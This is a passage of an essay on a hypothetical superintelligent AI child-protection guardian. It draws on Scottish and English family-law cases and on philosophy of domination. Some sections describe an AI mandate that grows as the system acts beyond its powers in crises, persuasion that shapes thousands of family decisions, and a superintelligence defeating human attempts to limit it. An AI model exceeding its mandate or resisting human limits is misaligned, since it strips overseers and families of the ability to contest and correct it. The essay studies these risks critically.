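Scotland tried to make information about children easier to share. The Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 would have given every child a "named person", a professional such as a health visitor or teacher who could advise the family, help it find services and raise concerns with other authorities. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of its ruling on the scheme, *The Christian Institute and others (Appellants) v The Lord Advocate (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2016), explains that officials could already disclose information about a child without consent if this was necessary to protect the child's "vital interests" or to carry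 out a statutory function. The Act would have allowed such disclosure if it was likely to benefit the child's "wellbeing" and likely to be relevant to an official's functions.

The justices unanimously held that the information-sharing provisions breached the right to private and family life. Authorities could have shared details of a teenager's contraception or pregnancy without telling her or her parents, even when there was no good reason for secrecy. But the justices accepted the named person service itself as proportionate, partly because requiring parents' consent to the appointment would leave less scope for early help. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Beyond the named person service*, ministers halted the scheme a week before it was due to start and said they were still committed to it. They dropped the compulsory version in 2019.

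The court could stop this because the power to share information was in a statute that parents and charities could read and challenge. A superintelligent guardian might not need any such power. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their ordinary interactions. It lists surveillance, persuasion and paternalism among the risks and recommends explicit consent from the user. But a toddler cannot consent, and a family that talked to an AI every day might reveal more than a social worker learns in months of visits.

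Better detection is welcome when it finds a child at 30 whom nobody would have found otherwise. But to find that child, the guardian would also have to look at the other two. Constant monitoring would damage the intimacy of family life, as Anca Gheaus also argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020). The guardian would therefore need a limit on when it may look as well as on when it may act, and some children in danger would stay hidden as a result.

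### Advice, persuasion and tutors

The guardian might seldom need to override parents if they usually took its suggestions. A suggestion burdens a family so little that, in the model, the first rule would justify making one to every family. A suggestion also seems to need no threshold, because the parents can say no.

Named persons were only going to offer advice and help too, but the UK Supreme Court saw a risk that parents would think they had to accept it, and that officials would treat a refusal as evidence of a risk of harm. Something close to this happened in Re B, where the parents' failure to cooperate with professionals became much of the case against them. The justices wanted officials to make clear that the help was voluntary, but it is hard for parents to treat advice as optional when it comes from somebody who can take their child away.

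Even an adviser with no such power can have a lot of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes long conversations in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about personal matters such as spending, dating and careers. Users kept asking whether their choices were all right, and often adopted the AI's judgements as their own. These users had at least chosen to ask. A guardian that offered parents one unrequested suggestion a day would make about 6,570 before a child turned 18. If the parents accepted nine in ten, it would have shaped about 5,900 decisions, even though no single suggestion would look like interference.

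*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) proposes judging AI advisers by how they affect a person's options over time. An adviser can be accurate and persuasive at every step and still leave its user less able to compare alternatives, turn to other people for help or change course. For parents, one practical check would be whether they could still explain a decision without citing the AI guardian.

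If every family listened to the same adviser, children's upbringings would also become more alike. In the Scottish judgment, which Stowe Family Law quotes on its blog, Lady Hale said that different upbringings produce different people, and that the first thing a totalitarian regime tries to do is "to get at the children" and separate them from their families' varied influences. A benevolent guardian could reduce that variety without intending to.

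*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The paper acknowledges that this could become paternalistic, particularly if a system has hidden values and nudges everyone towards them. It distinguishes "consented guidance", which users authorise for their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals.

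That distinction works well for an adult who asks an AI to help him drink less. It is harder to apply to a seven-year-old with an AI tutor, because her parents authorise the tutor and it then shapes what she wants. If her parents refuse the tutor and the guardian provides one anyway, not even her parents have consented. The parents in Mahmoud went to court over five storybooks, and a brilliant tutor that a child loved would influence her far more than those books.

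Parents should still be able to ask the guardian anything. The guardian should rarely speak first, and it should never count a refusal against the family. Imposing a tutor on an unwilling family is an intervention, however gentle, and should have to meet the same threshold as any other.

### A standard that keeps rising

Section 31's comparison of a child's development with that of "a similar child" resembles the moving floor in the model. If nearly every child had a superb AI tutor, a child without one might fall far behind what a court could reasonably expect. The test of reasonable parental care could also become stricter, since declining an excellent free tutor might look unreasonable. Mr Justice Hedley's remark that significant harm must be "something unusual" would give these parents little protection, because a child without a tutor would by then be unusual.

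A standard can also rise because officials change what they are trying to achieve. The Scottish policy was to shift from intervening after someone had identified a risk to a child's welfare towards promoting wellbeing early. Most people would support that aim as a reason to build playgrounds and hire health visitors, but it sets no natural limit on overruling parents, because almost any child's wellbeing could be higher.

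But the standard expected of parents should sometimes rise. Parents whose child died of pneumonia in 1900 may have done everything they could, while parents who refused antibiotics for the same illness today would be guilty of neglect. A guardian could allow for this by keeping the list of harms fixed while updating the means that parents must use to prevent them. Death from pneumonia was always on the list, so a new cure changes what parents have to do. Having a less capable tutor than the neighbours would not be on the list, so parents would not have to provide a better one.

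Better treatments would still reduce parents' discretion, but only where a child was in serious danger.

### What could hold the line

People might also deliberately widen the guardian's powers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, assumes that a superintelligence with a limited constitutional mandate at least tries to keep to it, but still expects the mandate to grow. Legislatures that like the results will hand over more subjects, and each transfer will be democratic. In a crisis the system may act beyond its powers, and people will approve afterwards because the action worked. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so a system that notices that diet affects injury, and schooling affects diet, will have a reason to extend its reach.

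The rise in English care entries after Peter Connelly's death shows how a crisis can widen intervention without any change in the law.

The guardian could act only against a short, fixed list of harms, such as starvation, beating, sexual abuse and the refusal of life-saving treatment. This is the nearest equivalent to the fixed floor, and it would resist all three pressures in the model.

The main objection is that the list would preserve its authors' mistakes. No country banned parents from hitting their children until Sweden did in 1979, so a list written in 1950 would almost certainly have allowed caning like that in the Twelve Tribes. Gheaus mentions that Roman fathers had the power of life and death over their children. The list would also include things it shouldn't. The officials who took Aboriginal children from their families, for example, might have put an Aboriginal upbringing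 on it.

People would therefore need to be able to amend the list. The guardian should have no power to do so, because otherwise the list would limit it only for as long as it agreed. In the arrangement that Rost examines, people must periodically renew the system's authority. Periodic renewal of the list would give each generation a chance to add a harm such as beating or remove an entry that reflected prejudice. It would do less to stop the list growing, since a public that had come to depend on the guardian might approve additions without much thought.

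A guardian that weighs the benefits of intervening against the harms will intervene more often as the harms shrink. Limits that no benefit can outweigh avoid this problem. Courts already have such limits, including the rule on unproved allegations in Re J and the Baby M court's refusal to compare homes. A guardian could have similar rules against moving a child merely to improve her life and against deceiving a family about what it is doing.

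These rules would hurt some children. In the model, a child at 41 would get no help against her parents' wishes, even if a trivial intervention would take her to 95. The best defence of the rules is that a guardian who could make an exception for her could make one for every other child too.

Such limits are also hard to draft for children. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI should serve human choices and never replace them with its own. The AI should not help one person coerce another, but it may protect someone from coercion. But when a person is too young to decide, the AI acts on its own values, which should favour the person's capacity to choose. The limit is therefore weakest for young children, to whom a child-protection guardian would apply it most often. A guardian that took "capacity to choose" seriously could find fault with the Amish, the Hasidic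 father in *Re G* and perhaps most parents.

Parents could appeal to a human judge whose ruling the guardian had to obey, since a ruling that was only advisory would be easy to ignore. Rost's example of an advisory check is a European procedure that lets national parliaments object to draft laws. Twelve parliaments objected to one proposal in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew it, but gave lack of political support as its reason.

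His more serious objection is that the judge may not be able to tell when the guardian is wrong. A central bank's safeguards can fail separately, since a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. With a superintelligence, the safeguards would all rely on people being able to assess its performance for themselves, so they would weaken together. In the invented example, a highly accurate guardian flagged 110 children and was wrong about ten, but a judge could not tell which ten. If she overruled the guardian at random, she would be wrong ten times out of eleven, and after a few tragedies she would probably stop overruling it.

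Judges could do better on questions that do not depend on the prediction, such as whether the alleged harm was on the list, whether the guardian had proved past facts with evidence people could check, and whether it had tried something milder first. Rost thinks independent review of this kind might keep a mandate within its limits. It would work less well for harms that lay entirely in the future, as in Re B. A list could exclude those harms unless the danger was grave and people could inspect some of the evidence.

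If the guardian could open a case only when a child asked, easy detection would matter much less, because the guardian would not be searching for cases. The list would still have to protect babies and children too frightened to ask. A persuasive guardian could also influence what a child asks for. A tutor that talks to a girl every day could, without any bad intention, lead her to want the help it may give only on request. Her request would be better evidence of her own wishes if she made it to a human being.

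A proposal from Gheaus would make this easier. She thinks parents should not be able to shut other caring adults out of a child's life except for the child's own sake, and she suggests mandatory early day care and a secular form of godparenting for every child. A girl who was unhappy at home could then turn to an adult she already knew and trusted. But every family would have to accept outsiders, even if no one suspected harm. An Amish or Hasidic community might find that more intrusive than a guardian that stepped in once in a generation. A voluntary version would still help many children, but it would miss those whose parents were most determined to isolate them.

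### Whether a benevolent master is still a master

A guardian that kept to its line perfectly might still make people less free. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Sparrow bases this objection on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On that theory, you are unfree if somebody could interfere with you whenever he chose and you have no effective way to resist, even if he never does interfere. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, quotes Pettit's image of a person whose doors are all open but who still depends on a doorkeeper who could close them.

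Sparrow compares people under a friendly superintelligence to the pets of kind owners. A dog may roam the house freely, but only because its owner allows it. He thinks it would not be enough for the AI to act only in people's interests, or to ask them what they wanted and then do it, because power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it and, in the end, overthrow whoever holds it. He argues that programming the AI never to want to harm anyone would not be enough either, unless its design made such a wish impossible. He doubts that people could design it that way, and adds that if its motives were fixed, its idea of human interests might drift away from people's own.

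Parents would still be raising their children by permission if a superintelligence set a very high threshold for intervening. They might try to please it even if they never heard from it.

Luck (2024) gives the best reply to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, whom nobody could overthrow, so anyone who accepts it should also hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks many people would rather give up the assumption that we should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity becomes corrupt and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury, and argues that it would be better to have a superintelligence that could stop this. He calls the right amount of freedom "optimal", meaning as much as people can have while the AI can still intervene when that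 is right.

His everyday example is that it would be wrong to stop a father who scolds his child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette. He also borrows Gheaus's point that parents already dominate their children, and that ending this would destroy the intimacy children need.

Gheaus's account also complicates Sparrow's objection. She counts power over a young child as arbitrary when it fails to track the child's interests, because the child cannot control or consent to it. A guardian that reliably protected a boy from a violent father would therefore reduce the domination in the boy's life, while increasing it in his father's. Sparrow's argument is mostly about adults, who would lose a freedom they had. A small child already lives under a power he did not choose, and the guardian would add a second that restrained the first.

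Luck's reply convincingly answers the claim that domination is never worth accepting. It is much less reassuring about the guardian, since he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. His example of the two fathers also assumes that the line between them stays fixed. Domination is a practical danger as well as a loss of status, because if a guardian's standard for intervening gradually expanded from cigarette burns towards harsh scolding, parents who could not contest its decisions could not reverse the change.

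Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider building a superintelligence at all. A less drastic response would be to let it report dangers and argue its case, while people who can be replaced decide whether to act and carry out the decision. Parents would then face roughly the kind of power they face now, but with a far better-informed witness against them. This would work only if judges could still reject the superintelligence's testimony and if it kept to this role. Sparrow doubts that it would keep to the role, because most people who worry about superintelligence expect it to be able to defeat human attempts to limit its power.
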